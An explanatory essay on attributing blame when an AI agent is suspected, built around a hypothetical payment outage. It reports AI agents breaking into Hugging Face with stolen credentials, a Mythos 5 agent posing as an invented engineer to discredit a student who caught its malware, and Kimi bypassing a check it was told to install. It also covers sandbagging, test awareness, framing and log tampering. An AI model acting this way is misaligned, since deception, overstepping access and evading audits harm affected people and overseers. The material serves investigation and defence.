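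This approach is weakest at the strategic layer when the suspect is an AI. Analysts in 2018 knew roughly what North Korea and Russia wanted from the Games. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a particular AI agent might want from shutting down a payment system, so an apparent mismatch with its motives is a poor reason to clear it or to suspect a frame. The tactical checks still work. If the payment investigators find a known criminal group's software on the servers, they should ask whether it could have caused the outage, when it arrived, and whether anything else about the attack depended on it. If the software did nothing except implicate the group, they should suspect that it was planted.

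### Framing another model, or another copy

Another AI system could be an even easier target, because investigators have fewer ways to tell AI systems apart. A model's name in a log is usually just a label that other software filled in. Some developers deliberately mark their models, for example by getting a model to memorise an artificial and abnormal piece of data, and Staeves and colleagues include such marks in their list of traces. A mark might help investigators tell the agent in the payment case from the second model, provided they can still query the system that acted.

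A mark that identifies a model can't distinguish between two copies of it, because both would carry the mark. Both would also tend to behave the same way if investigators ran them again. The copies differ in the instructions each received, the credentials it held and the commands it ran, and investigators can reconstruct that history only from records.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how confusing it can be to work out which agent did what. Agents working on the same task often chose nearly identical names, such as 23619B and 23619E. Wijk and colleagues at first took the word PHASEONE in the messages to be a stage of some project. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name, and that it usually meant the coordinator PHASEONE[big] rather than the agent with almost the same name that had founded the board. They were also unsure at first whether each name referred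 to one consistent agent, but became more confident once they had enough transcripts to trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it.

The agents also had trouble with identity, because anyone on the message board could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Another raised the concern that a message might be a malicious imitation. The agent CDA23 then announced that future orders to proceed would need a cryptographic signature. Each agent would publish a public key and sign its messages with the matching private key, so others could check that the messages came from the same source. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys, and the agents had sent 429 signed messages.

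This was a sensible response, but nothing tied a key to an agent except that agent's claim to the name, so whoever claimed a name first could hold it. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. An investigator who found a signed message could conclude that it came from whoever held the key, but would need the transcripts to learn which agent that was. A forged order with a valid-looking signature might mislead people more than an unsigned one, because readers would trust it.

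The known case of impersonation was an accident, and the agents adopted signatures to coordinate. Wijk and colleagues do not describe any agent posing as another so that investigators would blame the other agent. But the agents clearly understood that names on the board were easy to fake, which is most of what framing another agent would require.

Knowing which copy acted matters more for some purposes than others. If one copy of a model deliberately brought down the payment system, the operator has good reason to distrust every other copy, including the one someone tried to frame. But if the two copies worked for different people, confusing them could lead investigators to blame the wrong person for giving the order.

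### The people an AI agent invented

The clearest cases of false identity come from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models at simulated hacking challenges, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. In 10 attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not approved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

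In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent concluded without good reason that myNetwork, a real open-source program, would give it a way into its target. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) traces the error to the developer's email address, which used a domain the agent had already seen in the records of its test environment. The agent opened an account called miraholt31 on the code-sharing site GitHub and proposed a change containing hidden malware to the program.

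Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, noticed the malware and posted a warning. The agent replied that its change was harmless. It then used a second account to pose as Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, who said she had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent planned to post the second reply a few minutes after the first so that it would read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account thanked the second for its independent verification. The agent also altered the malicious code and claimed that the original version was left over from private testing.

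Demir told Reuters (2026) that he had thought the agent was human, and that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He ran the code in an isolated environment, checked it with another AI model, and stood by his warning. The developer rejected the change.

One agent controlled two accounts that supported each other with what looked like separate reviews, so an investigator who relied on agreement between witnesses could have been misled. The agent also left accounts behind with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them, so an investigator who attributed everything an account did to one agent would have been wrong.

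The conditions were unusual because a mistake in the setup had led some agents to believe that their task had no solution within the rules, and AISI had not told them to leave real people alone. AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that these people were real. In its reasoning, the agent sometimes seemed to recognise the real world and sometimes seemed to assume that everything was part of the test.

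No published account of these 2026 incidents shows an AI system deliberately framing a specific person for its own act. The Mythos 5 agent tried to make an honest accuser look mistaken, but Reuters does not report that it blamed him for the malware. Lena Brandt was invented, so there was no real engineer to take the blame.

The closest example of an AI system making someone else look responsible comes from one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It wanted access to a restricted dataset and had more than one stolen access token. It chose one from an account that looked well established, because that made the request more likely to succeed. Anyone reading the request later would have seen a real account holder's name on it. This counts as framing in its effect under the definition used here, although the agent's stated purpose was to get approval, not to incriminate anyone. The agent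 that disguised its malicious code with the bland description "Draft: CI diagnostics" also submitted it with stolen credentials, which hid who was behind it.

This sort of accidental framing is probably the more pressing problem. An agent can leave a trail to an innocent person just by using whichever credential works, without planning for an investigation. The lack of a known case of deliberate framing is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a successful frame would be recorded as an ordinary case with a human culprit. But that is no reason to assume there are hidden cases, and investigators who raise the 30% figure for their own agent should be able to explain why.

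### "The machine did it"

A guilty person can also claim that a machine produced the evidence against them. This defence is older than AI agents. In October 2003, a jury at Southwark Crown Court in London acquitted Aaron Caffrey, a 19-year-old accused of an attack that had disrupted computers at the Port of Houston in Texas two years earlier. The attack had come from his computer, and examiners found the attack software on it. Caffrey said that someone else had controlled his computer with a trojan, a malicious program disguised as something harmless. The examiners found no trace of a trojan, but the defence argued that it could have deleted itself.

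English juries don't give reasons, so nobody knows whether the jurors believed a trojan was responsible or merely thought the prosecution had failed to rule it out beyond reasonable doubt. Either way, the defence was weak. In the same year, prosecutors dropped charges of possessing indecent images against Julian Green after an expert found several trojans on his computer. Caffrey's defence, by contrast, could only explain why no trojan had been found. If a self-deleting trojan would leave no trace, the absence of a trace isn't evidence for or against it.

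Courts should not simply dismiss such claims. In the Post Office Horizon cases, British courts convicted innocent people by trusting a computer system over the people who used it. The claim is also much more plausible today. Caffrey had to persuade the jury that a hostile program might have been on his computer at all. The administrator in the payment case would not have to do this, because everyone agrees that the agent was there and could use at least some credentials. She would still have to make it plausible that the agent acted against her and forged the trace.

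People can also fabricate evidence against an AI. An AI agent is an attractive scapegoat, especially after a summer of news about agents breaking into computer systems. The log entry that first implicated the agent had a likelihood ratio of 6, partly on the assumption that the administrators would never use the agent's credential. If a guilty administrator would use it 30% of the time to shift the blame, the average chance of the entry if the agent is innocent rises from 15% to 30%. The ratio falls to 90/30 = 3, and the probability that the agent is guilty falls from 60% to 43%.

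If the agent forged the trace, it must have been running that night and able to use the administrator's key. Unlike a trojan in 2003, an agent that runs on a commercial model has to contact the developer's computers for each step it takes, so the developer may have a record of when it was active. If that record shows that the agent was idle throughout the session and for long enough beforehand that it could not have set anything up, forgery becomes much less plausible and the ratio against the administrator moves back towards 80. If the record shows that the agent was working at 02:14, her claim deserves a serious investigation. If the agent's model runs on the operator's own machines, there might be no record outside them, and her claim would be much harder to check.

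## Underperforming and deceiving while under investigation

If the developer's records show that the payment agent was working at 02:14, investigators will want to examine the agent itself. They can recreate the situation and change one detail at a time, read the agent's chain of thought, question it, test whether it had the skill the shutdown required, and look at what happens inside the model. All of these methods rely on the agent's behaviour under study. If it recognises that it is being examined (evaluation awareness), it could behave better than it did that night. It could also deliberately perform below its ability (sandbagging).

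### Running the suspect again

A replay requires access to the model, which investigators may not get. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers could not query it. The inquiry could therefore study what the agents had done, but not what they would have done if their tasks had been possible. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had asked in July for outside investigators to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. One purpose was to find out whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, which the transcript of a single incident can't show.

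Even investigators who have the model will find it hard to replay the incident faithfully. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that the agent may have interacted with live outside services, and suggests using a language model to simulate their responses. But if the agent noticed something odd about those responses, it might suspect that the situation was artificial.

Suppose the payment agent repeats the shutdown in 30 of 100 replays, but stops doing so once investigators remove an email announcing a drill. That would be good evidence that the agent believed it was carrying out a drill, which would make the shutdown a mistake.

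The post describes three ways such a comparison can go wrong. Two features may interact, so that removing the email has no effect unless investigators also remove an urgent message from a manager. The removal may be incomplete if, for example, a calendar entry still mentions the drill. Or it may have a side effect. If the email also said who was on duty that night, removing it changes what the agent knows about who is watching.

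A suspect that recognises the replay could do nothing wrong in any of the 100 runs, and investigators might conclude that the intruder did it. Faking a particular explanation would be much harder. To make the shutdown look like confusion over a drill, the agent would have to misbehave when the email was present and behave when it was absent, normally without remembering earlier runs. Copies of a model tend to reason alike, so the agent might still manage this, but it would have to guess what the investigators were testing. A replay in which the agent repeats the act is therefore usually more informative than one in which it behaves well.

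However, some of Google's Gemini models have recognised that a test was designed to detect a particular bad action and taken that action on purpose, apparently because they thought the test called for it. A repeated shutdown could come from the same habit, which would make it weak evidence about the original night.

### How often models recognise a test

Investigators can search the chain of thought for remarks such as "this may be a test", but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic found such remarks in some of its simulations of misbehaving agents, and chose its main cases from transcripts that had none. It says this is "far from enough" to rule out subtler forms of awareness. It also warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation, citing work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception.

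Published rates of evaluation awareness vary a lot between models. Neo Research, a Singapore-based safety lab, adapted an Anthropic test in which a fictional situation threatens a model's goals or continued operation. MEXC, relaying a 2026 South China Morning Post report, gives scores of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The figures are second-hand and come from one fictional setting, so they don't show what the rate would be in a replay of a real outage.

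Neo Research's 17% reflects both recognising the test and adjusting to it, so it does not measure recognition alone. DeepSeek's chain of thought suggested that the model knew the scenario was fictional but could not reliably turn that knowledge into a strategy. A more capable model with the same suspicion might act on it more effectively.

Investigators can remove some of the clues. If the developer kept the exact version of the model that was running on the night of the outage, that version cannot have learned about the outage from later training, and cutting off its internet access would keep it from reading the news. The model might still notice that the replay was artificial.

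### The case against Kimi K2 Thinking

The most instructive published study of this kind examines Kimi K2 Thinking, the model that bypassed a software check in 13% of runs. The user had asked it to install that check, so bypassing it broke the instructions.

In its chain of thought, Kimi often wrote things like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", or argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. *Model Incrimination* warns that a chain of thought is "not always faithful", so the researchers tested what these remarks suggested instead of treating them as a confession of laziness.

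The shortcuts became rarer when there were fewer errors to fix, which fits laziness. The main alternative explanation was that Kimi mistakenly thought it was not supposed to fix the errors. If so, it should sometimes have said this when the researchers described the situation in the third person and asked what to do, but it never did.

This is decent evidence that the shortcut was deliberate, though neither result is conclusive by itself. A model that found the repairs too difficult, rather than too tedious, might also cheat less when there were fewer of them. The paper therefore relies on agreement between independent experiments. *Position* (2026), a paper on the standards of misalignment research, recommends that the field adopt common levels of evidence and a diagnostic checklist for such claims.

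To test whether Kimi knew the user would disapprove, the researchers let it choose between a narrow and a broad review of its work. They compared runs in which it had cheated with runs in which it had honestly fixed everything, because a model might prefer narrow reviews for some unrelated reason. Kimi did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating.

They still refused to treat this as clearing Kimi. Even if Kimi had neither recognised nor misunderstood the test, it might have known that the user would object but been unwilling to cover up what it did. The test would have missed this, because it could only have caught a model that both knew the act was unwanted and hid it, while misalignment as defined here does not require hiding it.

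They advise changing one's mind very little when a prediction of guilt fails, unless there is strong reason to think the test would have caught a guilty model. One way to check would be to give the same choice to a model known to hide its shortcuts. If that model doesn't choose the narrow review either, the test fails to catch guilty models.

The approach needs a readable chain of thought, which is probably its greatest weakness against a suspect that is trying to deceive. Such a suspect could write innocent-looking reasoning, or write very little. Even a perfect detector that answers yes-or-no questions about the model's behaviour would not be enough, because investigators have to know what to ask. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results because it believed it was under a prompt-injection attack, and few people would have thought to test for that without reading its reasoning.

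### Testing whether the suspect had the skill

Suppose shutting down the payment system required an unusual skill. If the agent lacks that skill, somebody else did it. Investigators could test the agent on a similar task in a copy of the system, but a guilty agent has a reason to fail on purpose.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well people can spot deliberate underperformance. A red team of three or four people at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models with extra training. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, they had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, so that everyone could later confirm they had been hiding an ability. The other three hid nothing, but the red team could give models odd habits, such as switching languages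 or overusing double negatives, to make innocent ones look suspicious.

A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. In a second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

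The sandbagging models were hard to catch because they had learned to imitate the answers of a real weaker model, so their deliberate mistakes looked genuine. Models that had instead learned from an instruction to do badly were easier to detect. The models that were not sandbagging looked as if they were because of their odd habits.

Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance in every case, but training on other kinds of tasks did not. The same treatment sometimes improved innocent models too. This matters little to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, but an investigator who treats the improvement as proof of sandbagging will accuse some innocent models.

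Taylor and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their two games, which used ten models and one blue team, far too few to give error rates. In the harder game, both sandbaggers came from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The tests had clear right answers, which a break-in does not. The red team had also trained the sandbaggers to underperform. A model that decided on its own to underperform might discuss it in its chain of thought and be easier to catch, or it might adapt to the investigators and be harder to catch. A password-locked model may also be unusually easy to unlock.

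In the payment case, training the agent on a worked example of how to shut down the system might teach it a skill it never had, so investigators would have to ask how much it could plausibly learn from one example. They should also train only a copy, because training changes the model under investigation.

Underperformance can also have an innocent cause. In one experiment, DeepSeek R1 read documents about how a high score would affect its deployment, and often took them as an instruction to do badly. Investigators could accidentally produce the same result by giving the payment agent a file that explains what would happen to it if it passed.

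The opposite error is also possible, because a test of one agent may understate what a group could do, even if the agent tries its best. The agents on the Hugging Face message board reached goals that Wijk and colleagues think even long-lived agents of similar ability could not have reached alone. If the payment agent had been in contact with others, failing a test in isolation would show only that it could not have done the job by itself.

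### Looking for a hidden objective

Taylor and colleagues took their idea from an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in March 2025, in which auditors looked for a model's hidden objective without knowing what it was. Earlier blinded games of this kind did not let the red team build innocent models as traps. This matters for assigning blame, because an auditor who knows there is something to find can be suspicious of everything without risking accusing an innocent model.

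Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of the model from its auditing game. It has also trained language models to answer ordinary questions about their own internal activity, and tested whether they can uncover misalignment that came from fine-tuning. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of 56 models for practising audits. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and denies it when asked directly. Because every model in the set has a hidden behaviour, the set by itself can't show how often a method would wrongly flag a model that has none.

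Examining a model's internal activity is attractive because the model has less control over it than over what it writes. In AISI's game, probes correctly pointed to deception by one sandbagger across many tests. But the red team's double negatives also triggered the probes in innocent models, and the blue team found the results hard to trust. A deployed agent normally can't retrain itself to confuse a probe, but the people who trained it could, and they may also be under suspicion.

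Success on such practice models may also not carry over to real cases. When researchers create a misaligned model by training it narrowly on one behaviour, the training can leave traces that are easy to detect in the model's internals. A model that became misaligned during ordinary training might not have these traces.

When a suspect is good at passing audits, Redwood Research's *Incriminating misaligned AI models* suggests training a second model on the suspect's outputs and auditing that one instead. If the suspect is misaligned, the second model may inherit part of the disposition, which is enough for an audit to find. The second model could escape detection only if it also inherited the skill of fooling auditors reliably, because one slip could give it away. Investigators could improve their chances by choosing outputs that have nothing to do with evading audits. But a clever suspect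 might guess the plan and try to spoil it, and the second model might also learn to hide misalignment. Even if the method worked, it could only show that the suspect has a bad disposition. The investigators of the payment system would still need to prove that the suspect acted on that disposition that night.

### When the investigator is also an AI

Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading in the Hugging Face inquiry to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. These agents often managed large nested teams of their own and wrote well over a thousand pages. The humans checked selected passages but admit that in practice they had to defer substantially to the agents.

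The agents made ordinary mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which is more worrying in an inquiry into blame. The one that reported on the malicious code submitted with the bland description did not make clear that submitting it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board. Wijk and colleagues did not find either analysis agent plainly lying and have no specific evidence that the understatement was intentional.

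They also say their inquiry was "not robust" to deception by the analysts. GPT-5.6 Sol had joined other agents in activity it understood to be out of scope, and reading hundreds of transcripts about such cooperation might have made it more inclined to cooperate again. They noticed no lies but aren't confident they would have noticed any.

One critic of the inquiry called it unacceptable to have a suspect's own model read the evidence, and argued that the method would fail completely if the models really were conspiring, which is when an investigation would matter most. Others asked why the investigators had not used another developer's model.

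The reply is that the inquiry would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available, and this is clearly right. The investigators had six days on the premises and about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word). Even at 2 million tokens each, the transcripts would total 2.6 billion tokens. Someone reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years, to get through them.

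But this only shows that they needed an AI, not that they needed this one. A model from another developer would have been safer because it would not have been reading about copies of itself, though it could share some of the same habits. Two unrelated models could also read the same transcripts, and humans could focus on the passages where the models disagree.

Another easy check would be to add transcripts with known misconduct to the pile and count how many the analysts report. If they miss a third of the planted cases, they are probably missing much of the real misconduct too. This works well for detecting carelessness and excessive charity, but less well for deception, because an analyst that recognised the planted transcripts could report only those.

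The reassuring parts of the Hugging Face report depend more on the analysts' honesty than the alarming parts do. When the analysts point to a transcript that shows an agent using stolen credentials, a human can open it and check, but checking their report that no transcript shows an agent plotting to deceive people requires reading every transcript.

### What a failed test is worth

In the payment agent example, with its prior of 20%, suppose the shutdown required a particular skill, so a guilty agent must have it, while an innocent one has a 50% chance of having it. An agent with the skill that tries its best passes a test of that skill 95% of the time, and an agent without it always fails.

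If the agent is sure to try, a guilty agent has a 5% chance of failing the test and an innocent one has a 52.5% chance. A failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1 and lowers the probability of guilt from 20% to about 2%, which on these assumptions nearly clears the agent.

Now suppose the test is the same, but the investigators believe a guilty agent would sandbag half the time. Its chance of failing rises to 52.5%, the same as an innocent agent's. The ratio is 1, so a failure leaves the probability at 20%. A pass is uninformative too, since both kinds of agent would pass 47.5% of the time.

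Failure is stronger evidence of innocence if it continues after training on a correct example, because that training restored the performance of every sandbagging model in AISI's game. If a guilty agent would still fail 10% of the time and an innocent one 30%, continued failure is a third as likely from a guilty agent, and it lowers the probability of guilt from about 20% to about 8%. The 10% is a guess, and AISI's few password-locked models are weak support for it.

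### What a confession is worth

Investigators who question an AI suspect usually start a fresh copy of the agent that acted, show it the transcript, and ask why it did what the transcript describes. Unless the original agent left notes for itself, the copy doesn't remember the incident. It interprets the transcript much as an outsider would, perhaps with some advantage because it tends to reason in the same way as the original. Even an agent that is still running may give a reason that differs from what drove its behaviour.

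Some evidence suggests that models can describe their own dispositions. *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful* reports on versions of GPT-4.1 that became broadly misaligned after training on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. The experimenters measured how harmful the models' outputs were, how much harmful intent the models stated, and how harmful they rated themselves. All three rose together, and fell together when further training made the models safe again, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.90. The experimenters don't know whether this is self-knowledge or just a self-description that comes with the misaligned character. Some other misaligned models produce harmful outputs while identifying themselves as aligned, and the AuditBench models deny what they do. Self-reports may be useful for screening models that nobody has taught to lie, but a suspect in a serious inquiry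 is unlikely to fit that description.

A denial is therefore weak evidence of innocence. If a guilty agent would confess 30% of the time and an innocent one 10%, a denial lowers the probability of guilt only from 20% to 16%. A confession raises it to 43%, which still leaves the agent more likely innocent than guilty.

The 10% figure for false confessions depends heavily on how investigators ask their questions. Models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, and a fresh copy that reads a forged transcript may sincerely accept that it did what the transcript shows. If leading questions raise the false confession rate to 30%, a confession is no longer evidence of guilt. Investigators can estimate this rate by asking copies of the agent the same questions about an outage that the agent certainly did not cause.

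Police give more weight to a human suspect's confession when it includes details only the culprit could know. A fresh copy of the agent can draw only on what the investigators showed it, what the agent saved and what it can guess, so accurate details about the night may add no weight to its confession. But if the confession identifies an account that nobody had found, and the account exists and was used in the shutdown, the account is evidence whether or not investigators trust the confession.

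## Records the suspect could not reach

A hidden account on a server is good evidence because investigators can check it without trusting the agent. The same is true of any independent record, meaning one kept where the suspected system could neither write nor delete. Few records fully meet that standard, so investigators have to judge how close each one comes.

### Who could write to each record

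The table ranks the main sources in the payment case, starting with the ones an agent could most easily alter.

| Record | Who could normally write to it | What it could show about 02:14 |
|---|---|---|
| Logs on the machine where the agent works | The agent, the administrators, anyone with a stolen credential | Commands, files and results in full |
| The developer's central store | The developer's staff, or an agent that has broken into the developer's systems | What the model read and wrote, and when |
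| The victim's logs | The victim's staff, or an intruder with administrator rights | What arrived at the victim's machines and what it did there |
| Network and cloud providers' logs | The providers' staff | Which machines connected, when, and how much data they exchanged |
| Physical measurements, such as power use | Whoever maintains the meter | Whether the hardware was busy |

The records that are hardest to forge tend to contain the least detail. A transcript can include the agent's reasons, whereas a power meter can show only that some computation took place. In a shared data centre it can't show even that for one agent, because thousands of other jobs draw on the same supply. A meter would be most useful if the payment operator ran the agent's model on its own dedicated machine and had no developer's record to consult. But if the meter sends its readings to a server that the agent could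 write to, those readings are no more independent than the server's other records.

The ranking is only a starting point, because a capable agent may gain access that nobody gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines, and later of a cluster (a group of linked computers) at OpenAI. Investigators therefore need to establish what the suspect could reach at the time of the incident.

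In the payment case, the operator is the victim and also runs the machine where the agent works, so the first and third rows might describe the same server.

A record can also be out of an agent's reach and still not identify the agent. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, many of OpenAI's research workloads were designed to share one credential for the internal software repository. A log that recorded only the credential could not have shown which agent was using it.

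### How a log can show that someone changed it

If investigators can't keep a suspect away from a log, they can make later changes detectable. Tamper-evident logs do this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that produces the same string.

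Suppose the payment log has three entries. The software hashes the first entry, then hashes the second entry together with the first hash, and so on:

h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Now someone edits entry 2 to name the administrator instead of the agent. The four-character hashes below are made up, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
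|---|---|---|
| 1. 02:10, agent opens a session | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. 02:14, agent sends the shutdown command | b94a | 03d7 |
| 3. 02:15, payments stop | 5f20 | e86b |

The third hash depends on the second, so it changes even though nobody edited the third entry. If the editor changes only the text, anyone who recomputes the chain will get 03d7 where the log still has b94a. A more careful editor will also replace both later hashes, which takes a fraction of a second, requires no secret and leaves the log consistent.

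Only someone who already holds 5f20 can tell that this log is false. The latest hash therefore has to be kept somewhere the suspect can't change it, such as with another company. This takes little storage, because one short string covers every entry before it. The outside copy also exposes an editor who deletes the last entry, since the shortened log would end at b94a and would look complete without that copy to compare it to.

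The protection begins only when the hash leaves the machine. If the operator sends it out every hour on the hour, an intruder who gets in at 02:14 can rewrite everything logged since 02:00. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, addresses this with a scheme in which the machine uses a secret key to compute a code for each entry, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old key. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key and can recompute all the others. An intruder finds only the current key, which cannot be used to forge codes for earlier entries.

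A simple chain is also slow to check when the log is very long. Losey's *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* reports that OpenAI's inquiry into the July attack has involved more than seven billion logs. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach (2009), describes a design that arranges the hashes in a tree, so that proving an entry belongs to the log takes only a few of them. For a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes for such a proof, while a simple chain might need 800 megabytes. The design also needs outside auditors to compare the hashes they receive, because a dishonest log keeper could otherwise show different versions of the log to different people.

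However, none of this ensures that an entry was true when it was logged. The Hugging Face attackers got some transcripts to show commands that never ran, and a hash chain would have preserved those false entries. A chain also cannot restore the original text of an edited entry, so investigators still need a second copy. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of AI agents do, says that tamper-evident logging can prove integrity (that nobody altered the entries) but never completeness (that everything that happened is in the log).

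### When two records count as one

As with the two traces against the administrator, two records corroborate each other only if a single intrusion could not have altered both.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone altered the operator's command log, and a 5% chance that someone altered its access log. If the two events are independent, the chance that both logs were altered is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If one administrator account controls both logs and an intruder would change them together, the chance is still 5%, so the second log provides no extra protection against tampering.

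Most real cases fall in between. An agent that has altered one log will probably look for the other. If it succeeds in altering that one too 30% of the time, the chance that both are false is 1.5%, six times the chance if the alterations were unrelated.

Two records might fail together because they share a password or a server or, less obviously, because one was copied from the other. If a log is changed at 02:20, a backup made at 03:00 will contain the change. An incident report that staff write from the log will repeat it too, and a month later might look like independent evidence.

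### Tracing the Hugging Face attack from both ends

The July attack left records at two companies. Hugging Face could see the intrusion but not who was behind it, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know that they described a break-in at another company.

Losey reports that Hugging Face began seeing strong signs of an intrusion on 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that language models sorting through its security data helped detect the attack. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and correctly concluded that the attacker was an autonomous system of AI agents, but they did not know which model it ran on.

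The main source for these events was the attacking agents' own logs, not Hugging Face's. According to the company's later timeline, quoted by Schneier on Security, it reconstructed the roughly 17,600 known actions from the agents' logs on an outside machine that they had taken over and used as a base. It retrieved some of those logs while it was fighting off the intrusion. The agents had full administrator control of that machine, so judged by write access, this evidence belongs in the first row of the table.

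Hugging Face then matched the actions against logs from its own platform. This was a useful check but not a fully independent one, because the same agents had broken into parts of that platform. According to the disclosure, the company also separated genuine impact from "decoy activity", so it did not take every recorded action at face value. Still, the agents probably had little reason to falsify the logs on their base, since the scorer they hoped to fool was at OpenAI.

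OpenAI's half of the trace began on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected with its software repository, though nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an account at a third company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had been using that account for storage. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack. This was how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible, a detail Willison (2026) calls his favourite in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

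Two more things matched. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the network name of OpenAI's repository, and the same Organization 1 account.

These matches were a very good lead but not yet proof. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, and if the two that matched were among them, another attacker could have found them too. The agents had also entered the Organization 1 account with a credential exposed on the internet. The repository's name is stronger evidence because the repository was an internal service, although someone who knew the name could have planted it. OpenAI's report is suitably cautious and says that the credentials made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident and that the other matches strengthened the connection.

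The transcripts settled the matter, since they show the agents planning and carrying out the attack. They also fit an event that the agents did not control. Hugging Face says it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in OpenAI's transcripts lost access at that time. This kind of agreement is especially valuable because Hugging Face decided when to act, so anyone inventing the transcripts would have had to know about that decision and include it.

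But the victim's reconstruction was less reliable about motive. Without the agents' written reasoning, Hugging Face inferred that they had come to steal the test solutions, not to learn about the scorer. The payment investigators should expect the same difficulty. A bank's records might prove that a shutdown command arrived at 02:14, but they would not show whether the agent thought it was in a drill.

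### Who held the evidence, and when

A chain of custody is a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. The first holder of a digital file should compute its hash when collecting it, so that anyone can later check whether the file has changed.

This may not be enough, as the copy of the agents' message board shows. A hash computed when OpenAI made the copy on 20 July could not show what had happened to the board before then, and agents had held administrator rights over its cluster since at least the previous day.

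Wijk and colleagues doubt that agents altered the messages, for two reasons. In the transcripts they read, agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages but never succeeded. The agents also had little need to do so. The lack of need is the stronger reason, because failures by agents with few privileges are weak evidence of what agents with administrator rights could do later.

Agents may also have been able to alter the board for a week rather than one day. OpenAI's report says that on 13 July they obtained the key that the repository used to sign administrator passes, and an administrator can normally delete what a repository stores.

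OpenAI's response may also have changed the evidence. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. This was sensible in an emergency, but a proper custody record would state whether the copy was made before or after these changes.

Wijk and colleagues tested the board against the transcripts by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If someone had added large numbers of forged messages later, many of the 100 would have had no matching action. But a sample taken from the board can't reveal deletions, because a deleted message can't be picked. To test for deletions, investigators would have to start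 with messages that agents sent in the transcripts and check that they are still on the board.

Both records also came from OpenAI, and the investigators could request data but not retrieve it directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that the agents did not rewrite the board, but it would be much weaker if OpenAI were the suspect.

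An outsider with the transcripts could have compared them with Hugging Face's logs. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that Hugging Face asked for the transcripts and that OpenAI had not publicly agreed. *The Hugging Face Incident, Part Two* reports that members of a US House panel also asked for the raw logs by 24 August. OpenAI and the independent investigators published reports two days after that deadline. These are useful, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison from them.

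OpenAI handled an earlier system better, preserving the storage when it took its compromised repository offline on 5 July. The old messages it erased from the live service may therefore still exist.

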